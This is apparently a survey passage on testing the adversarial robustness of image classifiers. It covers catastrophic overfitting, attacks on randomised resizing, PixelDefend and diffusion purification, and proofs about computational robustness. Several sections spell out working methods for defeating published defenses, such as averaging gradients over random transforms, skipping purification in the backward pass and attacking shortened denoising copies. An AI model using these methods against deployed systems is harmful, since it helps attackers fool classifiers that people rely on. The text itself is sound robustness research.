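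Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of passes through the training data, a fairly robust network dropped to 0% accuracy against PGD while continuing to do well against the one-step attack. They could detect the collapse with only five steps of PGD on a single small batch of images. Exposing the weakness of logit squeezing on MNIST took up to 2 million gradient steps per image, so no single number of steps suits every defense. *N-FGSM*, a later method that adds more noise to the training attacks, outperformed several other remedies, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that it too suffers catastrophic overfitting at larger perturbation budgets.

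Wong and colleagues also measured how much further a longer attack could have lowered accuracy. For small MNIST networks, they calculated exact robust accuracy with a program that represents the network as a set of equations and inequalities. With a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a network with ordinary adversarial training had 97.66% accuracy under PGD and an exact robust accuracy of 96.7%, so unlimited computation could have lowered the result by only about one point. For the network with one-step training, the figures were 97.53% and 96.8%.

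This is the best evidence here that a moderate attack can come close to the exact figure, but it covers only tiny networks and a small perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.3, the exact calculation was too large to finish. On ImageNet, where no exact figure was available, Wong and colleagues found that increasing restarts from one to ten lowered accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43% at a budget of 2/255. That agrees with the MNIST result, though ten restarts would miss almost every image on which a single restart succeeds with probability p = 0.0001.

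### A million iterations

In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, Qian and Wegman (2018) ran one of the longest attacks on record for a single image, with up to a million iterations. They were comparing adversarial training with their own networks, whose outputs never change by more than the input does in L2 norm (a Lipschitz constant of 1). The table gives accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change each image by an L2 distance of up to 3.

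| Maximum iterations | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | L2-nonexpansive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% | 20.1% |

After 100 iterations, even the ordinary network, which had no defense, seemed considerably robust. Testing any attack on an undefended network is a useful check, because if the attack fails there, its failure against a defended network is very little evidence that the defense works.

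Qian and Wegman used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The adversarially trained network looked best until somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 iterations, and then fell behind. A longer run can turn a failure into a success by shrinking a change the attack has already found until it is within the size limit, which here was 3. In one case, the attack made the network read a 0 as a 5 with a change of size 4.4 after 1,000 iterations, and with a change of size 2.1 after 10,000.

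The comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training, because Mądry and colleagues had trained that network against L∞ changes and Qian and Wegman attacked it with L2 changes. They chose it because the only L2-trained networks they knew of had done worse under L2 attacks. The table therefore shows how slowly an attack can converge, but it doesn't show that adversarial training fails within the threat model it was designed for. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, with an L2 limit of 1.5, most of the fall came much sooner. The adversarially trained network scored 13.9% after 100 iterations, 9.4% after 1,000 and 9.0% after 10,000. Ten runs of 1,000 iterations lowered it to 8.7%, slightly better for the attacker than one run of the same total length.

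Qian and Wegman attribute the steady 20.1% to their networks' certificates, which guarantee that no attack can change the label within a radius of half the gap between the two highest scores. But the average gap on MNIST was 2.8, which gives an average radius of only 1.4, so for a typical image the certificate doesn't cover the distance of 3 that the attacker could use. The steady 20.1% is consistent with real robustness at that distance, but most of the evidence for it is that the attack stopped making progress.

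### What a flat curve leaves open

An attack can stop making progress because it has found all the adversarial examples or because it cannot find the rest. For example, a network might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying an image. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD then stays at its random starting point, and 1,000 steps return the same image as 20. A plot of the attack's success rate against the number of steps is flat, even if another attack could find an adversarial example for every image by ignoring the rounding when it computes the gradient.

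Real cases are rarely so obvious. *ME-Net* (2019) describes a defense that deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and then reconstructs them with a method for filling in incomplete matrices. Its designers combined this with adversarial training and attacked the result on CIFAR-10, using approximate gradients to get past the reconstruction. The best version compared with ordinary adversarial training as follows:

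| Attack steps | ME-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.8% | 45.0% |

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks that circumvented a series of published defenses, including ME-Net, which uses random preprocessing. Attackers had already broken similar defenses, but ME-Net's designers had tested theirs thoroughly with attacks adapted to it and judged it sound. Increasing an attack from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered ME-Net's accuracy by only 0.7 points, which by the usual rule means that the attack had run for long enough. But every step used the same approximation to the gradient, so the test could not rule out a better attack.

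The error can be large. Level-set control and the classifier that combines several image resolutions both stayed more than 50% accurate under PGD, but lost much of that accuracy once the attackers changed their method.

The loss can mislead in the same way as accuracy. A loss curve that has levelled off shows that a run has settled, but not how many images the network now misclassifies. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step attacks on 3,000 images per network and found that the average loss levelled off before the end. But the curves looked much alike for adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracy. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks more clearly.

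Stable accuracy under more steps and restarts is better evidence of robustness when other attacks give consistent results. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, tested a CIFAR-10 defense that adds randomness inside the network. Accuracy stayed stable with 1,000 steps and with ten restarts. They also averaged gradients over the randomness, which did not strengthen the attack, and found that Square Attack and attacks transferred from other networks did worse than direct gradient attacks. A defense that only hid its gradients would probably have failed at least one of these checks. The checks don't prove robustness, but together they cover several ways PGD could have failed.

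### Shorter tests in recent work

The logit pairing results are eight years old, and most testers now also run AutoAttack or parts of it, but some still use flat curves as part of their evidence. *MemLoss* (2025), which presents a new form of adversarial training, reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls only slightly as the steps and restarts of PGD increase, and concludes that the attack is close to its full strength and that the defense does not mask gradients. The first conclusion is reasonable for PGD, but the curve alone doesn't establish the second. *MemLoss* also uses AutoAttack, which better supports the claim that the defense does not mask gradients.

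Restarts can also raise an attack's success rate without changing how networks compare. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares transformers that use a modified attention mechanism with standard ones. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on both kinds, but the modified networks remained at least as vulnerable as the standard ones. The reversal between logit squeezing and adversarial training shows that testers can't assume a comparison will hold, especially when one of the networks may be masking its gradients.

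Other researchers have shortened their tests to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced AutoAttack with 40 steps per run instead of 100, on a quarter of the test images. Together these changes cut gradient computation to about a tenth. The justification is that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps, and extra steps rarely break robust ones.

Extra steps often make little difference against networks with ordinary adversarial training. In the ME-Net comparison, such a network had 45.2% accuracy after 40 attack steps and 45.0% after 1,000. But the general rule that extra steps don't break robust images is circular, because a tester calls an image robust only after the attack has failed on it. ViT-B/16, one of the pretrained networks that Huang and colleagues tested, lost most of its remaining accuracy between ten steps and 200. On the logit-squeezed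 MNIST network, 70.6% of the images would have counted as robust after 40 steps, but only 5.0% survived the longest attack.

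## Whether an expensive attack stays expensive

An attacker can easily run a thousand steps of PGD when each gradient takes a fraction of a second. Some defenses make each gradient much slower to compute, or seem to require thousands of gradients per step, and their designers have argued that a thorough attack would take too much computation. In the best-documented cases, other researchers still found a way to attack these defenses, often with far less computation than the designers had expected.

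### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed the defense that resizes and pads each image at random. It takes an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, resizes it to a random width r between 299 and 330, and places it at a random position in a blank square of 331 by 331. A picture r pixels wide fits in (332 − r)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

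$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2=12{,}528$$

Xie and colleagues thought the strongest attack would have to fool the network under all of these patterns at once. They attacked 21 fixed patterns instead, because attacking all of them would take extremely long and might never converge. On the Inception-v3 network, a one-step attack with a budget of 10 brightness levels lowered accuracy to 32.8%. Their iterative attacks lowered it less. Carlini and Wagner's attack left only 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns it targeted, but the network still classified 62.9% of the altered images correctly when it drew new patterns.

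Xie and colleagues took this to mean that adversarial examples rarely work across patterns. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack had fitted its images too closely to 21 particular patterns. Their own attack averaged gradients over freshly drawn patterns, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

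Here t is a random pattern for resizing and padding the image, and k is the number of patterns that the attacker samples at each step. The random error in the averaged gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, whether there are 12,528 patterns or 12 billion. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. PGD can also tolerate some error in each gradient, since it takes many steps and draws fresh patterns each time.

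The attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, with a slightly smaller budget of about 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten random draws. They also attacked stochastic activation pruning, another randomised defense, which switches off random units in the network. There they found that ten samples per step, about 1,250 times fewer than 12,528, gave useful gradients.

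Even the full enumeration was feasible. Computing 12,528 gradients at each of 100 steps takes about 1.25 million gradients per image, and Mosbach and colleagues later computed up to 2 million for a single MNIST image, although with a much smaller network. A secret key chosen from 12,528 patterns would have less than 14 bits of entropy.

### Skipping the backward pass in PixelDefend

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned which images are probable, to search near each input for a more typical image. An exact gradient has to pass back through the whole search. The PixelDefend paper set aside a direct attack because of the computation this takes and because the gradient tends to shrink to almost nothing along the way.

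Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning forwards as usual but left it out when they worked back to the pixels. A cleaned image g(x) looks almost the same as the original x, so they treated the cleaning as if it changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Each step of this attack runs the cleaning once, as an ordinary prediction does, and then makes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The attack failed completely when the attackers replaced the cleaning in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. With the cleaning kept in the forward pass, the attack lowered accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. The attackers used a generative model closely related to PixelDefend's, because a trained copy was available. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

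### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models are generative models that start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until an image appears. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification, in a defense they named DiffPure. It first adds a moderate amount of noise to the input x:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

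where ε (here random noise, not the perturbation budget) is different every time and α sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 denoising steps. The noise should swamp the attacker's small changes but leave the cat recognisable. With too little noise, the attacker's changes survive, and with too much, the cat doesn't.

This defense is hard to attack by gradient because every gradient has to pass through 100 runs of a large network. The usual method stores the intermediate results of each run, so its memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation and uses the same amount of memory for any number of steps. The computation was still so heavy that they ran AutoAttack, with 20 gradient samples per step, on only 512 CIFAR-10 images.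 At 8/255, accuracy was 70.64%, more than five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data.

They also tried Square Attack, which left accuracy at 85.42%, and took this as direct evidence that gradient masking did not explain their result. But this check, like RobustBench's automatic warning, fails when gradient-based and gradient-free attacks are both weak, as they were here.

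Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method gave inaccurate gradients. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical equation solver. They instead used ordinary backpropagation through a shortened copy of the defense, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The copy had 20 denoising steps, the most that fit in 40 gigabytes of memory in their experiments.

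PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples per step left accuracy at 74.38% using adjoint gradients and 46.84% using gradients from the shortened copy. Copies with fewer denoising steps produced weaker attacks, leaving accuracy at 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four. AutoAttack was also weaker than plain PGD, leaving accuracy at 63.60% with gradients from the 20-step copy.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) computed gradients through all 100 denoising steps. To save memory, they stored only some intermediate results and recomputed the rest when needed, which takes longer. The table compares the tests on a larger classifier than the one used for the figures above.

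| Test of DiffPure | Denoising steps per gradient | Attack steps | Samples per step | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 100, adjoint method | 100 per run | 20 | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | 20, shortened copy | 200 | 20 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | 100, full gradient | 200 | 20 | 45.83% |
| Li and colleagues | 100, full gradient | 200 | 40 | 45.64% |
| Li and colleagues | 100, full gradient | 400 | 20 | 46.16% |

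Doubling the samples or the steps made no difference beyond random variation, so this attack had probably run for long enough. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the original 70.64% as a figure that later testing found to be too high. But DiffPure's accuracy did not collapse as random resizing's had. None of these tests pushed it much below 46%, while an undefended network scores zero under such attacks.

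The fall from 71% to 46% did not require much more computation. Li and colleagues calculate that 200 attack steps, with 20 samples per step and 100 denoising steps per sample, take 400,000 runs of the denoising network per image. The original test used a version of AutoAttack with two attacks of 100 steps each, also with 20 samples, so an image that survived both also went through about 400,000 runs. The attacks differed mainly in the quality of their gradients.

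The attack is still slow. A single experiment by Lee and Kim, with 30 denoising steps per gradient, took almost ten days on one A100 data-centre GPU. If that experiment covered their usual 512 images once, each image took a little under half an hour. At the same rate per step, gradients through all 100 denoising steps would take about an hour and a half per image.

The shortcut that worked on PixelDefend, treating the purification as if it changed nothing, doesn't let the attacker avoid this computation. DiffPure keeps about 81% accuracy against that shortcut. The designers were right that a good attack on DiffPure takes a lot of computation, and the attackers did it.

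An attack that uses little computation can also mislead designers about whether a change improves their defense. GDMP, a similar defense, steers the denoising so that the cleaned image stays close to the input. Lee and Kim tested it with its original steering, with another kind, and with none. Under the shortcut attack, all three versions had accuracies between 74% and 76%, so steering seemed harmless. But steering made the defense much weaker when they attacked with gradients from a shortened copy. Accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with the original steering, and 6.88% with the other kind.

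### Getting the same result with fewer steps

Attacks on ordinary networks have also come to take less computation. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) modified PGD to choose a random step size, between zero and twice the usual size, for every pixel value at every step. Where ordinary PGD would move every value by 2 brightness levels, this version might move one value by 0.3 and its neighbour by 3.7. The randomness helps keep the search from jumping back and forth between the same points.

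On an adversarially trained MNIST network, 100 random-sized steps lowered accuracy to 91.68%, while 500 ordinary steps lowered it only to 91.91%, so the random-sized steps needed at most a fifth of the computation for the same effect. The gain on CIFAR-10 was less clear. 100 random-sized steps lowered accuracy to 45.20%, about the same as ten ordinary runs of 20 steps (45.21%), with half the computation. But a single ordinary run of 100 steps lowered it to 45.29%, so most of the reduction in computation came from running one long attack instead of ten short ones.

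In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) stopped the attack when they detected the same back-and-forth movement. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the budget allows each to move by 8 levels, and the step size is 2. The first value stays at its upper limit of 108. The second is at 100, and the gradient pushes it up to 102, then back to 100. The image is now the same as it was two steps earlier. PGD with a fixed step size chooses its next step from the current image alone, so it will repeat these two steps forever.

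Their program keeps a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation it has visited, and stops when one recurs. It can't miss an adversarial example that the full run would have found, because the remaining steps only revisit images that it has already tested. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, the results on five of their twelve defended networks were:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, either way | Total steps, ordinary PGD | Total steps, stopping at cycles | Saving |
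|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 91% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 42% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.8 million | 0.18 million | 96% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 2% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 5.9 million | 0.27 million | 95% |

Where the savings were large, running time fell by nearly as much. But on two CIFAR-100 networks, PGD rarely entered a cycle within 1,000 steps, so the method saved almost nothing.

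The saved computation matters more to testers than to attackers. When PGD succeeded, it typically needed only two or three steps, with or without the new rule. Nearly all the computation went into images it failed on, and the rule lets a tester stop sooner on those. An attacker who can choose among many images also benefits, by moving on to the next image sooner.

A PGD run that uses little computation can't always replace a larger ensemble. On all but one of the ImageNet networks, it gave an accuracy within one percentage point of the result from RobustBench's attack ensemble. The gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100, which is enough to change a ranking. Doldo and colleagues also compared PGD with APGD on seven networks, and PGD found more adversarial examples on five of them. On XCiT-L12 for CIFAR-10, APGD left accuracy at 70.09%, while PGD left it at 59.05% and used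 about a thirteenth as many steps on the surviving images. That gap is surprisingly large, since APGD did slightly better on average in Croce and Hein's tests of 43 models, and it is worth checking before anyone abandons APGD.

Cycle detection can't speed up attacks on DiffPure or other randomised defenses. Their gradients change from one computation to the next, so an attack that returns to the same image won't necessarily repeat the same steps.

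### What the defense costs to run

Random resizing adds almost nothing to the time a prediction takes. DiffPure adds about 100 runs of a large network to every prediction, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable for real-time use. The figures from Li and colleagues give the ratio between the attacker's work on one image and the defender's:

$$\frac{\text{attacker}}{\text{defender}}=\frac{200\times 20\times 100}{100}=4{,}000$$

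The number of denoising steps cancels out of the ratio, so adding steps, like enlarging a network, increases the computation for the attack and for every prediction by the same factor. The count leaves out the attacker's backward passes. If these double the attacker's work, as Hou and colleagues estimate for ordinary attacks, the ratio is about 8,000. But the attacker does this work only for images worth attacking, while the defender purifies every image that arrives.

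Li and colleagues tested whether the long denoising was needed. They used DDIM, a faster way to run a diffusion model that adds no new randomness as it removes the noise. Accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. Using one step instead of 100 lowered accuracy on unaltered images only from 93.50% to 91.80%. The other 99 steps had multiplied the attack's computation by about 100 without making the defense any more robust. With the original, randomised denoising, however, going from ten steps to 100 raised accuracy under attack from 41.02% to 45.83%.

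The ratio can also be much lower than 4,000, because an attacker doesn't have to copy everything the defender does. Lee and Kim designed a stronger defense that purifies each image eight times in a row, using 470 denoising steps in total, then repeats the process ten times and combines the answers. Each prediction takes 4,700 runs of the denoising network. Their most effective attack on it used a shortened copy with seven denoising steps, so 200 attack steps with 20 samples each took 28,000 runs. That is about six times the work of a single prediction, or roughly 12 times if backward passes are counted.

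This defense kept 55.82% accuracy, nine points more than DiffPure with the same classifier, but used 47 times as much denoising. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept 63.38% under AutoAttack with no denoising. Purification also weakened networks that were already robust. Adding it to one adversarially trained network lowered accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues, using adjoint gradients, had found that the combination helped.

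### Deterrence and delay

None of these experiments involved a real attacker deciding whether an attack was worth the money, but the computation required did limit what researchers tested. Li and colleagues left a classifier built from a diffusion model out of their comparison because each prediction takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as purification, which was more than they could run. They also used a 100-class subset of ImageNet because the full dataset required too much computation. Lee and Kim ran 20 attack steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Defenses that are slow to attack therefore tend to get weaker tests, which makes their reported accuracy less trustworthy.

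The heavy computation needed to attack a defense has mostly just delayed the refutation of its robustness claims. Attackers broke random resizing and PixelDefend within about a year. DiffPure's original robustness figure stood for ten months, from May 2022 to March 2023. Each time, attackers found another way to compute the gradient, so the computation measured for one attack is a poor guide to what future attacks will need, unless there is some reason to think that no more efficient method exists.

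Expense protects better against an attacker who has a deadline or little to gain. An attack that takes an hour and a half per image is useless for altering the next frame of a live game. If an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the same attack costs about $3, which might deter someone who wants to mislabel one holiday photograph. It would hardly deter a spammer whose picture will reach thousands of people, and the price per use falls if the result of one search can be reused.

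Some defenses have also held up against attackers who knew little about them. Random resizing, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second in the NIPS 2017 contest, where attackers could not see the defenses. On photographs of house numbers, Li and colleagues tried three attacks that could only query the system, two of them with 5,000 search steps. The attacks cut an undefended network's accuracy to between 9% and 17%, while accuracy with DiffPure stayed at about 92%. Purification may therefore protect an operator who keeps the network secret and limits queries, but only until someone obtains a copy of the system.

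## Whether the cost of attack can be proved high

Known attacks on DiffPure take a lot of computation, but nobody has shown that an attack can't succeed with less. Showing this would require a proof that covers every attack within the computation limit, including those nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers routinely make such arguments, and several groups have tried to apply their methods to classifiers.

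### Defining computational robustness

Sanjam Garg and three colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define the idea through a game, as cryptographers usually do. A referee and an attacker play it as follows:

1. The referee draws training examples and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The referee draws a fresh input x with correct label y, and gives both to the attacker.
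3. The attacker may query h and draw more examples, and then returns an input x′.
4. The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions and h gives it a wrong label.

The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of positions in which they differ. (For images, this is the L0 norm.) The classifier may also answer "tampering detected", in which case an attacker who has altered the input loses.

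The adversarial risk of h is the best chance of winning that any attacker in a given class has. Write R_b for the risk when attackers can make at most b changes but have unlimited computation. Write R_{b,s} for the risk when they must also carry out the attack with a circuit of at most s logic gates. A classifier is computationally robust with risk α if, for every polynomial s(n),

$$R_{b,s(n)}(h)\le\alpha+\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

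Here n is the length of the input, and negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c. Limits on computation matter only if R_b is clearly larger than α. If α is 0.05 and R_b is 0.9, adversarial examples exist for 90% of inputs, but attackers with polynomial-size circuits succeed on only about 5%.

By this standard, an attacker who runs 20 steps of PGD is no different from one who runs a million, because both numbers are constants and any polynomial eventually exceeds them. The definition describes how the attacker's work grows as inputs get longer, so it has no consequences for images of one fixed size, such as CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each. To make a claim about CIFAR-10, a designer would have to replace the polynomial with a particular number of gates.

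The order of moves determines how to count the attacker's preparation, which the time limits in games and contests left unclear. The attacker's circuit exists before the game starts, so the time spent designing it doesn't count. But the referee then trains h on fresh examples, so the attacker can't prepare an attack on that particular network. When a designer makes a claim about one finished network, the attacker can prepare for that network too.

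Recent theory also limits the defender's computation. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) models attacker and defender as circuits that exchange messages in two or three rounds. The defender can create a private string during training and use it when classifying, without sending it to the attacker. This string resembles a secret key, which the usual full-knowledge threat model does not allow.

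### Independent inputs are easy to attack

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that computational robustness is impossible in one broad setting. They assume that the n values of an input are independent of each other (a "product distribution") and measure changes by Hamming distance. Suppose a classifier gives wrong answers on a share μ of unaltered inputs. A polynomial-time attack can then raise its error to any chosen level ρ below 1, while changing on average at most

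$$b=\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

values per input. The attacker only needs to query the classifier, look up correct labels and draw random inputs. It makes no difference how the designers trained the classifier.

The square root comes from concentration of measure. For example, if a classifier's input is 10,000 fair coin flips and it goes wrong whenever at least 5,082 are heads, it goes wrong about 5% of the time. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker can push 99% of sequences into the error region by changing at most about 200 flips, or 2% of them. Similarly, almost every input lies within roughly √n changes of any error region of reasonable size, however irregular its shape.

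With coins and a known threshold, the attacker simply turns tails into heads. With a neural network, nobody has a description of the error region, so knowing that it is nearby doesn't show the attacker how to reach it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody supplied a method, adapting an attack on protocols in which several parties toss a coin together. The attacker goes through the input one value at a time and keeps track of the chance of ending in the error region if all later values are random:

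1. If some replacement for the current value would raise this chance by at least a small threshold τ, the attacker uses it.
2. If there is no such replacement, but the value already there would lower the chance by τ or more, the attacker swaps it for one that does not lower it.
3. In all other cases, the attacker leaves the value alone.

After the last value, nothing random remains, so the chance is either 0 or 1. It started at μ, so the attack fails only if the chance falls by μ to 0. Each value that the attacker leaves unchanged moves the chance by less than τ, and on average these values don't lower it. Random movements of that size over n values typically add up to no more than about τ√n, so a total fall of μ is very unlikely if τ is well below μ/√n.

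The same argument limits the number of changes. Each change raises the chance by at least τ compared with leaving the value alone, and the chance can rise by at most 1 − μ in total, so the expected number of changes is at most about (1 − μ)/τ, which grows in proportion to √n.

Independence matters because the attacker assumes that later values have the same distribution whatever the earlier ones are. In photographs, pixels depend on each other. If the top half of a picture shows a cat's ears, the bottom half probably shows the rest of the cat, and an image with independent pixels would look like static. Hamming distance also differs from the usual L∞ budget because it limits how many values change but not how much each one changes.

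Even for independent inputs, the guarantee becomes useful only at large sizes. With 5% initial error and a target of 99%, the formula gives about 5,100 changes for an input of 3,072 values, which is more than the input contains. For a million values it gives about 92,000 changes, or 9% of the values, and for 100 million it gives 0.9%.

A polynomial-time attack can also take very long to run. In the million-value case, τ is about 0.000015, and estimating a probability to that precision takes at least 200 million random samples for each value in the input, or some 200 trillion runs of the network for a single attack. The theorem rules out a general proof that attacks take more than polynomial time, but this attack is too slow to use in practice.

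### A classifier that checks signatures

Garg and colleagues, two of whom had proved that negative result, then found a problem in which limiting the attacker's computation does help. They start with any classifier h that makes few mistakes on unaltered inputs but has adversarial examples within b changes, and build a protected version of the classifier's task.

Their main ingredient is a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message should take an infeasible amount of computation. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

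Every input in the new task consists of the original input x, a short signature of x, and the public key for checking the signature. Each input gets a new pair of keys, so the learner needs only ordinary examples. An error-correcting code adds enough redundancy to the public key that a decoder can recover it even if some fixed fraction of the bits are wrong. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns h(x), and otherwise it reports tampering.

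An attacker with limited computation then has no effective attack. Changing x alone makes the signature invalid. Signing a changed x requires a forgery, and PGD does not help because a nearly correct signature, like a nearly correct cipher key, fails just as any other wrong one does. Replacing the public key with the attacker's own would make signing easy, but the decoder undoes any replacement within the perturbation budget. Finding a different valid signature for the same x would not change the classifier's answer.

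An attacker with unlimited computation can find an adversarial example for h and then try every signature until one works. Suppose the coded key is a million bits long, the code corrects errors in up to 10% of them, the signature has 500 bits, and 20 changes are enough to fool h. Then the unlimited attacker needs at most 520 changes, while an attacker with limited computation fails even with 100,000. The signature has to be short because a long one would force the unlimited attacker to make many changes too.

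Some systems must answer even when an input looks suspicious, and Garg and colleagues give the example of a program that reads traffic signs. For these systems they built another task, in which the label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Each input contains n copies of the signature, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which exceeds the perturbation budget, and a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. Attackers with limited computation almost never succeed, while those with unlimited computation succeed on every input labelled 0. Half of all inputs are labelled 0, so accuracy falls to 50%.

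### How artificial the problem is

Both tasks are clearly unlike image recognition. In the version with no refusals, the classifier only checks signatures. In the other version, h is as easy to fool as before, and all the protection comes from the wrapper around it.

The wrapping would not stop a real spammer. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a spammer could alter a picture, sign it with a new secret key and attach the matching public key, and the picture would pass the check. The theorem excludes this attack only because replacing the coded key takes more changes than the budget allows, and a spammer has no reason to limit changes to the key. Accepting only a single trusted key, held for example by a camera manufacturer, would prevent this attack. But the system would then reject every photograph that someone had cropped or compressed, and it would certify where pictures came from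 without making the network more robust.

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their example is ad hoc. They answer that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help at all, and that the number of ways to alter a long input grows exponentially, which leaves room for a large gap between limited and unlimited search. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker, because a photograph can also be altered in a huge number of ways and PGD still finds harmful alterations in a few steps. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural problems such as image classification can have computational robustness.

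### What a gap would imply

They also proved a result in the opposite direction, concerning NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A standard example is deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. A computer can check a proposed choice quickly, but it may not be able to find one quickly.

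Suppose a classifier has a real gap: limited attackers succeed with probability at most α, and unlimited ones with a noticeably higher probability β. Suppose also that a computer can draw examples and measure distances efficiently. Anyone can then manufacture hard formulas:

1. Train the classifier h and draw a test input x with label y.
2. Write the statement "some x′ within b changes of x gets a wrong label from h" as a logical formula. Any solution to the formula contains an adversarial example.
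3. Repeat this many times, and combine the results into one formula that asks for solutions to more than a share (α + β)/2 of them.

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, about 500 out of 1,000 such formulas have solutions, but an efficient solver finds solutions to only about 100. A combined formula that requires solutions to 300 of them is almost certainly satisfiable, but the solver usually fails to solve it. Combining formulas again makes the solver's chance of success negligible.

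The gap therefore implies that some NP problems are hard on average, and hence that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is a famous open question, and proving such a gap without an unproved assumption would settle it. A designer who wants a proof that attacks require a lot of computation can therefore hope for the kind that cryptographers have, which starts from an assumption that many people have tried and failed to refute.

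It is unclear whether a gap would also be useful in cryptography. Cryptography needs hard puzzles whose maker knows the answer, but in this procedure the person who writes the formula doesn't know an adversarial example.

### When the hard work falls on the defender

Other theorems that link robustness to hard computation show a difficulty for the defender, not the attacker. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why all known classifiers were vulnerable. They listed four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They constructed a task for which the obstacle is computation. A robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contain enough information to identify it, but learning it takes exponentially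 many queries in the "statistical query" model. Learners in this model can ask only for averages over the data, and most common training methods, including gradient descent, use data in this way.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), describes a task in which limited computation hurts the learner. One class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator that imitates randomness. The generator depends on a large number N = pq, and someone who knows the factors p and q can tell the classes apart even after large changes to the input. Under a standard cryptographic assumption about arithmetic modulo N, no efficient learner without the factors does noticeably better than guessing.

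They then give each input one extra value, which reveals the label. An ordinary learner gets nearly perfect accuracy by reading that value, and an attacker can defeat the learner by changing it, which takes almost no computation. The cryptography only prevents the defender from learning anything better.

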